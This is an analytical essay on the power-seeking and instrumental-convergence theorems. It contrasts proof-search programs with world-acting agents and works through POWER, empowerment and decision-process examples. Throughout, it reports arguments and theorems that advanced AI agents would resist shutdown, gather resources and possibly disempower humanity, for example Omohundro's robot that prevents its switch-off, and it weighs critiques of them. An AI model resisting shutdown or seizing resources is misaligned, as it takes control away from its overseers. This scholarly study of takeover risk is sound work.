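# Keeping options open inside a search and seeking power in the world

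## Searching for an answer and acting on the world

A theorem prover is a program that looks for a proof of a mathematical statement. At many points it could continue in more than one way, so it tries one and stores the others in memory in case the first fails. A robot that collects batteries and piles them up in its own corner of a warehouse also keeps options open, because the batteries give it more choices tomorrow. But the robot takes them from a common stock, so other machines and people have to do without them. The prover's stored alternatives only take up a little memory that the program already had, and storing them changes nothing outside it.

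The difference matters because of a long-running argument that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, since resources and continued operation help with nearly any goal. Alexander Turner and co-authors later proved similar theorems showing that, in many settings, optimal agents tend to keep their options open, which the researchers call seeking power. These theorems can seem to apply to any program that keeps alternatives available, including a theorem prover.

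A *search process* is a procedure that generates candidates (chess moves, proof steps, plans), scores them and returns one. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) finds roughly this pattern in the standard search algorithms, though it notes that people disagree about cases such as natural selection. An *actuator* is any channel through which a system's choices change something outside its own computation, such as a motor, a network connection or a payment account. A *sealed search* is a search process with no actuators. It is an idealisation, since no real program is quite sealed. Every computer gives off heat, and somebody normally reads the answer. *Option-keeping* is choosing so that more alternatives stay available later, and the term applies to a theorem prover as well as to a robot.

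### Goals that many agents would share

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. These include self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In the accompanying conference talk, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and it will act to prevent it.

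In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and worded it more carefully. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire physical resources without limit.

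In the talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal "by taking actions in the world". He then says that the same pressures apply whether a system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His list includes theorem provers as something one might use to build such an agent. A prover that only stores and expands branches takes no actions in the world, and the argument gives no reason to think it would start to.

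Bostrom's clause about situations has a similar effect. He allows that agents without the technology to acquire resources with little effort may not find it worthwhile, and he notes in a footnote that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. A useful thing gives an agent a reason to act only if some available action leads to it. More computers would certainly help a proof search, and Bostrom lists running faster and for longer among the uses of extra resources, but a sealed search has no action that would get it another computer.

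### A decision process with three states

The theorems are about a mathematical model rather than reasons. The model is a Markov decision process, or *decision process* for short. It has states, actions, rules for how each action leads to a next state, and a reward function that scores the states. It usually has a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. An agent is optimal if its choices maximize the total discounted reward.

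A delivery robot, for example, might have three states. At the *dock* it has a full battery and can either stay or leave on a *long trip*. The trip drains the battery, so the next state is always *flat*, where the robot remains. Each step at the dock is worth 1, the trip is worth 5, and the flat state is worth 0. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and leaving after the first step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the optimal robot stays. With a discount rate of 0.5, staying is worth 2 and leaving is worth 3.5, so the optimal robot leaves. The two choices are worth the same at a discount rate of 0.8.

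Staying keeps more options open, because a robot at the dock can still reach every state and a robot on the trip can reach only one. But staying is not always the best choice, even for a patient robot. If the reward for the trip rises from 5 to 12, then at a discount rate of 0.9 leaving is worth 11.8 and staying is worth 10. So anyone who claims that optimal agents *tend* to keep their options open has to specify over which rewards and at which discount rates.

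The same arithmetic applies to a theorem prover with the same rewards, whose three states are "two proof branches in memory", "one branch deleted to make room for the other" and "search over". The robot model is a *world-level description*, whose states are states of the world outside the computer. The prover model is a *search-level description*, whose states are stages of the search and whose actions are computations. A theorem about decision processes applies to both models if both meet its conditions, though it concerns a robot that keeps occupying a dock in the first and a program that keeps using a few kilobytes of memory in the second.

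### Selection and control

AI safety researchers have made two main attempts to distinguish searching from acting. The earlier is Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). It responds to a definition under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score well. Demski thought that people were using "optimiser" for two clusters of things, and that they made mistakes when they treated them as one.

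His prototype of *selection* is simulated annealing. The algorithm constructs a candidate, such as one setting of a neural network's weights, gets feedback on how good it is, and repeats this many times before outputting a single choice. It can construct any candidate in the space. Looking at one candidate does not make another better or worse, and only the final output matters. His prototype of *control* is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators. It flies exactly one path and cannot try another for comparison. Every decision along the way affects both how well it does and which possibilities remain for later decisions.

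This last feature matters for option-keeping. A missile that veers left may no longer be able to reach the targets on its right. In pure selection, every candidate remains available no matter how many others the algorithm has looked at, so it has no need to keep options open. If theorem provers were pure selection processes, a theorem about option-keeping would not apply to them.

Demski points out that every evaluation in a search uses processing power, so an algorithm's choices about what to evaluate next have consequences it can't undo. He describes skill at making these choices as controller-style. If a prover has time for a thousand steps and uses five hundred on a hopeless branch, it can't recover them, just as a missile can't recover the fuel it has burned. The search is therefore a real decision process, and a stored branch is a real option in it, though the program uses up only its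 own allotted computation.

Demski tried several ways to distinguish selection from control more sharply and was not fully satisfied with any. Perfect feedback does not work as a criterion, because gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, often has imperfect feedback and still looks like selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Asking whether choices change later choices works better, but it fails on the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Demski counts this problem as control because each pull wins or loses real money, even though no pull changes the machines. His best candidate was the contrast between *offline* methods, where only the end result counts, and *online* ones, where each outcome along the way counts. But natural selection seems to be online,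 and he was sure that it was selection.

### Map and territory

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth (2021) instead starts by asking where the things that an optimiser compares are located. In his example, someone wants to find the rock in a pile whose mass comes closest to a reference weight without going over. She can weigh the rocks one at a time on a balance scale and throw away any that are heavier than the reference weight. She compares each of the others with the best rock so far and keeps the heavier of the two.

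Alternatively, she can weigh every rock first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run down the list making the same two comparisons on the numbers. She must then also go back out and find the rock with the winning mass, which can be difficult if she never labelled the rocks. Both procedures use the same algorithm, but Wentworth calls the first *search-in-territory* and the second *search-in-map*.

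She can make the spreadsheet before she knows what it is for, and reuse it to find the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total mass. The balance scale needs fewer assumptions, because it only has to show which of two rocks is heavier. The spreadsheet can be wrong because of a badly calibrated scale, corrupted data, or a mistake about which rock is which.

Wentworth was not writing about power, but his rock example illustrates how keeping an option open differs between the world and a search. Keeping a rejected rock in the pile as a fallback takes up ground and stops anyone else from using it in a wall, while keeping it as an option in the spreadsheet only means not deleting a row. The spreadsheet can't move a rock, so someone has to walk out to the pile, which a program could do only through an actuator.

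Wentworth thinks his distinction is usually the right one to use when people talk about selection and control, because the options not taken exist only in a model of the world. For questions about power, it seems better to keep both distinctions. A proof search with a time limit is search-in-map, but its choices close off later ones, so on Demski's account it is partly control. Demski's distinction helps to tell whether a choice closes anything off, and Wentworth's helps to tell whether what it closes off is a row in a table or something other people could have used.

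### Where the distinctions blur

Real systems mix the two. Demski classes a chess program as a controller because it cannot take back a move in a real game, but inside it considers a great many moves and evaluates each one. He says that putting a search inside a controller is the best way anyone knows to make a very powerful one. So whether the program is a search or an agent has no single answer. Dropping a line of analysis and moving a rook are choices at different levels, and a program could keep many lines open in its analysis while playing moves that leave it few options on the board.

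In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019), David Manheim places gradient descent somewhere between selection and control, and highlights the scoring step. An engineer searching for a good rocket design could in theory build and test every candidate, but in practice she scores them in a proxy model. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Manheim also says that most optimisation goes back and forth between the model and the real world. This makes it hard to call a search sealed on the basis of its algorithm alone. If someone connects the scoring step to a launch pad, the search can act on the world even though the code that proposes designs is unchanged.

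Others who commented on Wentworth's post doubted that there was a sharp distinction. One pointed out that a spreadsheet is physical too, so the two procedures differ only in where they store the information. Another thought the difference was a matter of degree. A third described using a phone map to get roughly to the right place and eyesight to find the exact spot, checking both often. The point about physics is correct, since storing a proof branch changes the charge in some memory cells, but it weakens the distinction less than it appears to. The battery robot is a concern because its choices alter things outside it that someone else may need, whereas the memory cells already belong to the prover. Nor is it a problem that the difference is a matter of degree. A prover that fills its allotted memory is close to the sealed case, and one that can start jobs on other people's machines is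 far from it.

Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two types of analysis rather than two types of object. An analyst treats a selection process as a controller when she looks at it from outside and asks how its one output fares in the world, and she treats a controller as selection when she looks at it from inside and writes down its options and their values. He thinks a game-playing program needs both treatments, and admits that he is probably still somewhat confused. If he is right, whether a program counts as selection or control depends partly on how the analyst looks at it, but whether it has a network connection does not. An analyst who has proved something about the stages of a search also needs a further argument before she can conclude anything about the world outside it.

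That argument is especially easy to skip when the candidates are plans. NicholasKees and janus observe that some steps are useful for a wide range of targets. For example, almost any plan for a long-distance trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it appears even in a search that only produces plans. For the same reason, a planning program might include "acquire more computers" in many of its candidate plans, but no computers are acquired until a person or machine carries out one of those plans.

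Suppose a mathematician proves that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. Before applying the result to a program, we have to specify whether those options are branches in the program's memory or things in the world, such as batteries in a warehouse.

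## What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked what optimal agents usually do in a given environment when nobody knows their reward function. Their running example is a decision process with a start state and three ways out. One leads to a dead end, where the agent remains forever. Another leads to a left-hand room with two states. The agent can stay in the first, but from the second it must go straight back to the first. The third leads to a right-hand room with two states, and the agent can stay in either. Once the agent leaves the start, it can never return.

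### Options as lists of visits

In the theorems, an option is a whole future rather than a single next state. Each *policy*, a rule that fixes an action for every state, produces a *visit distribution*. This is a list of how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits given less weight according to the discount rate, γ. The delivery robot at its dock has two such lists. At γ = 0.9, staying gives 10 discounted visits to the dock and none elsewhere, while leaving gives 1 visit to the dock, 0.9 to the trip and 8.1 to the flat state. Multiplying these visits by the rewards of 1 for the dock, 5 for the trip and 0 for the flat state, then adding the results, gives values of 10 for staying and 5.5 for leaving. The rewards enter only in that last step, so the lists depend only on the environment.

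The options at a state are all the visit distributions that the agent can produce from there. A dead end has one. The first state of the left-hand room has two, since the agent can stay or alternate with its neighbour. Each state in the right-hand room has three, because the agent can stay, move next door and stay there, or alternate. Alternating in the right-hand room is never strictly better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward, so it can be left out of the proofs.

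### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each reward function as a goal and define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, V(s, γ, R) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent with that reward function would collect from s onwards, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front converts the discounted total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

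Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the dead end gets the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. In the right-hand room an optimal agent goes to the state with the higher reward and stays there, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, which is 2/3. In the first state of the left-hand room the agent gets the larger draw only at every other step, so its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Each additional option adds less. A third state in which the agent could stay would raise 2/3 to 3/4, and a hundred such states in total would raise it only to 100/101.

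An action *seeks POWER* relative to another action if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. No other agents appear in this definition, and the options need not involve resources.

### What "most" means

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function in the distribution assigns 1 to the dead end and 0 to every other state, then the dead end has the highest POWER possible. Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements so that their claim does not depend on one choice of distribution.

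Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
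| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

The six rows are the *orbit* of the first row. Death is best in two of them and staying alive is best in four. These counts would be the same with any three different numbers in place of 10, 5 and 0.

Turner and colleagues compare this count to a vote. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements give it more POWER than the other state as give it less. "Most" can therefore mean an even split. Rearrangements that give the two states equal POWER count for neither side.

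The proofs pair up the rearrangements. Suppose that both states in the left-hand room have a reward of 1 and all other states have a reward of 0. At γ = 0.9, the first state on the left then has a value of 10 and the states on the right have a value of 0. Swapping the rewards of each left-hand state and its counterpart on the right reverses the comparison. Every reward function that favours the left has a partner that favours the right, and no two share a partner, so those favouring the left can never outnumber those favouring the right. The pairing works because the options on the right *contain a copy* of those on the left. Once the labels are swapped, the agent can do anything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand room.

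### Choices that the agent cannot take back

*Proposition 6.9* applies this reasoning to a choice between two actions. Call them the wide action and the narrow action, and suppose that the options after the wide action contain a copy of the options after the narrow one. Turner and colleagues prove two results, each with its own condition:

- If the agent can never return to its present state after the narrow action, then for most reward distributions the wide action leads to at least as much POWER on average.
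- If the agent can get from its present state to the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them there (or an action with identical effects), then for most reward distributions the wide action is at least as likely to be optimal.

Both results hold at every discount rate. If the wide action also offers an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse statements are false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The running example meets all these conditions, with going right as the wide action and going left as the narrow one. In another of their examples, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase permanently removes options, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

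The result about POWER applies only if the narrow action is irrevocable. A robot that puts down a tool and can pick it up again has closed nothing off, so the result does not cover it. *Proposition 5.5* limits how much a reversible choice can change POWER. If rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore loses almost no POWER by leaving a high-POWER state if it can return in one step. This also matters for any program that can backtrack.

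### Where patient agents end up

Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, because the timing of every visit has to match as well. *Theorem 6.13* avoids this problem because it covers only agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the case γ = 1. The reward such an agent collects on the way to its final situation doesn't affect the average. The theorem uses the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state instead of discounted visits. In the running example, the agent might spend all its time in the dead end, all of it in one of the right-hand states, or half in each of the left-hand states.

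Suppose that a large set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of a small one, and that neither set shares any state with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best. For most reward distributions, an agent that maximises average reward is at least as likely to end up in the large set as in the small one. As a result, these agents tend not to settle in any given state for ever. If the designers represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

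In Pac-Man, for example, "game over" is one such state, and a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. If a thousand of these consist of staying in a single state, and all the rewards are different, then "game over" is the best of these 1,001 endings in only one of every 1,001 rearrangements of the rewards. This holds even though hardly any of the rearrangements look like the game's real scoring system. But the theorem only covers where agents end up, not how they get there, so a robot could idle in the middle of a room for an hour and then move on without contradicting it.

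### When gaining POWER is a detour

Optimal agents don't always go where they will have the most POWER. The blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives a counterexample in which someone can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. After trade school, she can still go to college.

Suppose only the careers carry reward, and each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Trade school keeps all three careers within reach, so for a very patient person its POWER is close to 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. College leads to two of the careers and has a POWER of 2/3. But one of those two is the best of the three in two cases out of three, and then going straight to college is better. Trade school is the right first step only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues report the same four numbers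 for an abstract environment in an appendix.

The two measures diverge because POWER averages the value of the best available future, while the chance that an action is optimal depends only on how often it beats the alternatives. Proposition 6.9 does not apply here because the trade school route leads to the college careers a step late and so does not offer a copy of the direct route. According to the post, no theorem can show that agents always seek out the most powerful states. The states an optimal agent goes to also depend on its starting state.

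### Empowerment, a measure without rewards

*Empowerment* is an older measure of control, which Turner and colleagues take from Christoph Salge and co-authors. It is the information capacity of the channel from an agent's actuators to its later sensor readings, meaning the greatest number of bits that someone could learn about the agent's actions by looking at its sensors n steps later. If nothing in the environment is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about, so an agent that can produce any of eight readings has an empowerment of 3 bits. An agent with no actuators has an empowerment of zero.

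Empowerment needs no reward functions, but Turner and colleagues point out that it requires an arbitrary choice of n. In one of their examples, it alternates between two values depending on whether n is even or odd. It can also miss differences in control. They describe two environments in which an agent can reach the same number of states at every distance, but can choose an early state and a later state independently in only one of them. Empowerment is the same in both, while POWER is higher where the choices are independent. They grant that someone could adjust empowerment to handle such cases. POWER also has a drawback, because its values depend on an assumed distribution of rewards.

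### Agents that are not optimal

POWER also assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that any given person could follow a policy that has her buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that she has the power to win the lottery. They suggest calculating POWER from only the policies that the agent has found. Their example has five possible final states, two of which are almost impossible to discover. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 by this measure. It rises to 3/4 when the agent can find three of the final states and to 5/6 when it can find all five. The agent gains this kind of POWER by learning, without any change in the environment.

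Turner and Tadepalli do not assume optimality. They consider any procedure that takes some setting as input, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome with some probability. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed rearrangement of the setting always switches its choice from the first set to the second. In the Pac-Man example, whenever the utilities lead the procedure to choose death, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry leads it to choose survival. Leaving ties aside, at least as many rearrangements therefore favour survival as favour death. If n different rearrangements each switch the choice from death to survival, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many favour survival. In the Pac-Man table, n is 2.

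Many different procedures meet this condition. One picks an outcome at random and ignores the utilities. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that chooses death regardless of its setting fails the condition. Turner and Tadepalli also look at the first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions. If an agent maximises its immediate reward, at least four times as many rearrangements lead it to one of the other four actions as lead it to press "down". This has little to do with power in the ordinary sense, since the same is true of any four actions compared with the fifth. The connection with power comes from the fact that, in many environments, staying alive or gaining control makes more outcomes available.

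For trained systems, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting agent. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extend this line of work in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). In a forum comment, Jannes Elstner says that their work points more directly to particular agents seeking power. Turner's theorems concern agents selected from an ensemble, so they don't show that a given agent will probably seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, still treats Krakovna and Kramar's result as one about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, rather than about achieving power.

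### From open options to power over people

People often cite these theorems in arguments that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall well short of showing this. Something can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. And an agent that pursues some power need not pursue enough to disempower everyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

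This seems right as a criticism of how people use the theorems, but not of the theorems themselves. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they do not yet understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests how that second question might be answered. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested. Each then has complete control over the toppings, and nobody is worse off for it. But if agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. Whether keeping options open harms anyone therefore depends on who else is around and what they want, which a single-agent decision process leaves out.

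Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and samples her desires at random. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. But when one choice leads to others, he finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. For example, if Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one, there is a one in ten chance that today's prize is the best.

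Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six and otherwise gives her the same choice again. Playing is rational for most of the desires she might have, because it can lead to more choices later. The best reply comes from Tarsney's proof that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose a situation whose possible results include all those of the alternative and some more. An agent that survives can usually produce roughly the same result as its death would have by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. This reply doesn't cover Gallow's example, because the safe option also ends all further choices. But Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit his condition, since nearly every action rules out something that another would have allowed.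 Gallow has also noted in an online discussion that Sia's bias towards later choices can conflict with her bias towards leaving less to chance, and that he does not know which would be stronger.

### What counts as a separate option

Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of all the agent's other options, then by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions make it optimal to go there. If we accept this conclusion, designers can easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If we object that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, we can no longer argue that agents avoid shutdown just because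 it is only one state.

It seems better to accept the second alternative and count more carefully. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem includes only rearrangements that are possible settings of the procedure. If no plausible goal distinguishes the four-hundredth sheep from the four-hundred-and-first, then Dreamland should count as roughly one state. Many plausible goals may still distinguish among the things an agent could do by staying in operation. This saves the argument about shutdown, but only after someone decides which goals are plausible and which states really differ, and different decisions can lead to different results. Someone has to make the same decision when the states are stages of a computation.

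### How likely the rearrangements are

The vote also gives every rearrangement the same weight. Thorstad says he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but he does not think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements in which he commits a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues that if people trained an agent reasonably well, it is not just luck that the agent values being shut down. In his earlier paper, he complains that theorems with no assumptions about designers show at most that they should use some judgement.

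Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and elsewhere that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although this may be hard. Tarsney gives a stronger defence. He argues that if most possible goals lead to power-seeking, and nobody can be sure before deployment that training has removed the tendency, it remains a reason for concern. He adds that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be more than enough to worry us. But his defence depends on how hard it is to train the tendency away, which he says he is unsure about. The theorems can't settle that question because they don't model how training produces goals. They are a good reason not to assume that an agent with unknown goals is safe, but counting possible goals is a poor way to estimate what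 any particular system will do.

Tarsney questions whether power can serve as a general prediction of what agents will choose. POWER is a single number, so for a given distribution of rewards it ranks every pair of states. But Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can guarantee that an agent with random goals is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first situation, because it is certain to get an outcome it likes instead of having an 11/12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. So which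 situation an agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of agent is more common.

Tarsney himself gives the best reply to this. *Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other situation for every agent in his model, and power that comes close to absolute is nearly as attractive. If future AI agents have a good chance of gaining such power, it matters much less that lesser kinds of power are often impossible to rank. But if they face many strong rivals, and bids for power are risky and rule out things they may want, Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what they will do.

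## A small proof search, worked through in numbers

In this example, a program searches for a proof in a tree with seven nodes. From the root it can go left, to a node with one leaf, A, or right, to a node with three leaves, B, C and D. Each leaf is a finished candidate proof.

The numbers for this tree come from applying Turner and colleagues' definitions to proof search, which they do not discuss. These numbers depend on whether the states are things in the world or stages of the search, whether the program can go back, and how much computing time it has.

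### The world around a sealed search

Suppose that the program is a sealed search and that the states describe the world outside it, such as the stock in a warehouse or the weather. The world then carries on in the same way whether the program goes left or right. Turner and colleagues call two actions *equivalent* if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. In this world-level description all the program's actions are equivalent, so none of them seeks more POWER than another. (The formal definition counts ties, so strictly speaking each action seeks POWER relative to every other. That is a quirk of the wording.)

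The program still has positive POWER. Let each state's reward again be an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each future step is then worth 1/2 on average whatever the world does next, and the program can't improve on that, so its POWER is 1/2 at every discount rate. A brick in the warehouse has the same POWER. If the rewards ran from 0 to 10 instead, both would have a POWER of 5, but neither would have any more control. A single value of POWER therefore means little until we compare it with a bystander's POWER under the same rewards.

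Proposition 6.9 doesn't change this. The options after going left are the same as those after going right, so each set contains a copy of the other, and neither direction is optimal for more reward functions than the other. In fact, every policy is optimal for every reward function.

Empowerment is zero in this case, as it is whenever the agent's actions make no difference to the outcome (Jung, Polani and Stone, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, 2012). This result depends on what we count as part of the agent. In *Empowerment* (2013), Christoph Salge and co-authors allow an agent to have a memory, separate from its actuators, where it stores past sensor readings for later decisions. A stored proof branch belongs in that memory. If we counted the memory cells as part of the environment, any program that can write to them would have some empowerment.

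A third measure, *individual power*, makes the bystander's position easier to see. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares it with empowerment. To calculate it, one lists some goals, works out the chance that a person would attain each goal if she pursued it, raises each chance to a fixed exponent of at least 1, adds the results and takes the logarithm. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen in the world, each with a chance of 1/4 whatever the sealed search does. With an exponent of 1, the chances add up to 1, so the search scores the logarithm of 1, which is 0. An agent that could bring about any of the four events at will would score 2 bits.

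Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that empowerment limits how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. For a sealed search the limit is zero, so watching the warehouse would not reveal which leaf the program preferred. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can achieve anything it might want. A program that could do nothing but set a status light to any of 1,024 patterns would have 10 bits of empowerment. In their simulations of random environments, the measures were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

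### Choosing a branch for good

Now let the states be the nodes of the tree, which makes this a search-level description. Suppose the program has memory for only one branch, so it deletes the other as soon as it chooses. When it reaches a leaf, it stays there. The reward for a leaf is how good it would be to finish there, for example because the proof is short.

From the left-hand branching point, the program can only go on to A, so its POWER there is 1/2. From the right-hand one, it can go to the best of B, C and D, so its POWER there is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. These values hold at every discount rate.

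At a discount rate of 1, only the final leaf matters. Each of the four leaves is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal for 3/4 of reward draws. Counting rearrangements gives the same ratio, because four different rewards can be assigned to the leaves in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the best one on the right. At lower discount rates, the rewards of the two branching points also affect the choice. Going right is then optimal for 67.5% of draws at a rate of 0.5 and for half at a rate of 0.

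Both parts of Proposition 6.9 apply here. The program can't return to the root, and it can reach the leaves only by choosing a branch. The right branch contains a copy of the left one, which we get by swapping the two branching points and swapping A with B, and it also contains C and D. So a search with no actuators can fully satisfy a power-seeking theorem. But by going right, the program preserves three candidates in its own memory. In the world-level description of the same run, its POWER is still 1/2 whichever way it goes.

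The result also depends on B, C and D being different options. If they were the same proof with the variables renamed, no sensible reward function would distinguish between them. Going right would then lead to one option rather than three, its POWER would fall to 1/2, and it would be optimal only half the time. This is the problem of Thorstad's Dreamland again, but it is easier to solve in a search. A programmer can often make the prover recognise and delete duplicates, whereas nobody has an agreed procedure for deciding which states of the world are duplicates.

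### When the program can go back

Most search programs do not throw away a branch for good. Suppose this one stores all seven nodes and can stay where it is or jump to any other node in one step. After going left it can return to the root, so the condition about irrevocable choices fails, and Proposition 6.9 no longer shows that going right leads to more POWER. Proposition 5.5 applies instead, and at a discount rate of 0.99 it caps the difference in POWER between any two nodes at 0.01.

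In this case the difference is zero. From any node, the program can go straight to the best of the seven and stay there, so every node has a POWER of 7/8. Going right isn't optimal more often than going left either, because the optimal first move is a jump to whichever node has the highest reward, and each of the seven is equally likely to be that node.

Many programs instead backtrack one step at a time. To get from A to B, the program would have to go back to the left-hand branching point, then to the root, then down the other side. That takes four steps, so at a discount rate of 0.99 the POWER of A and B can differ by at most 0.04. If the root offers no moves except left and right, the other part of Proposition 6.9 still applies, and going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as going left. If the best leaf is on the right, the shortest way to it starts by going right,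 even though going left would not trap the program.

So backtracking removes most of the difference in POWER between branches, though it doesn't remove every tendency to prefer one. This also depends on the search not acting in the world. Veloso and Stone, in *FLECS*, describe a planning program that simulates carrying out the early steps of a plan while it is still working on the rest. Simulating a step temporarily commits the planner to doing that step before the others. If the planner can't complete the plan, it restores the previous simulated state and tries something else. *FLECS* distinguishes this from systems that mix planning with real execution, because a planner must always be able to undo a simulated step.

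### Counting inspections

Backtracking restores the program's place in the tree, but not the time it has used. To account for that time, let each state include which leaves the program has inspected and how many inspections it has left. Suppose that exactly one leaf contains a correct proof, that each leaf is equally likely to contain it, and that the program can recognise the proof when it inspects it. Its chance of success is then as follows.

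| Inspections | Left branch only | Right branch only | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

If the program can switch branches freely and inspects the leaves in random order, it finds the proof half the time with two inspections and 3/4 of the time with three, wherever the proof lies. A program with only one inspection gains nothing from the wider branch, because it has no time to use the extra leaves. If the program starts on the right, being able to switch branches makes no difference until the fourth inspection.

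This changes if some leaves are more promising than others. Suppose the chance of a proof is 40% at A and 20% at each of the other leaves. With one inspection, the program should go left. With two, it succeeds 40% of the time on either branch if it can't switch, but 60% of the time if it can inspect A and then switch. Three of the four ways to assign these percentages to the leaves put the 40% on the right, so a vote among rearrangements favours going right. But the program has a value estimate for each actual leaf, and the vote is no reason to ignore those estimates.

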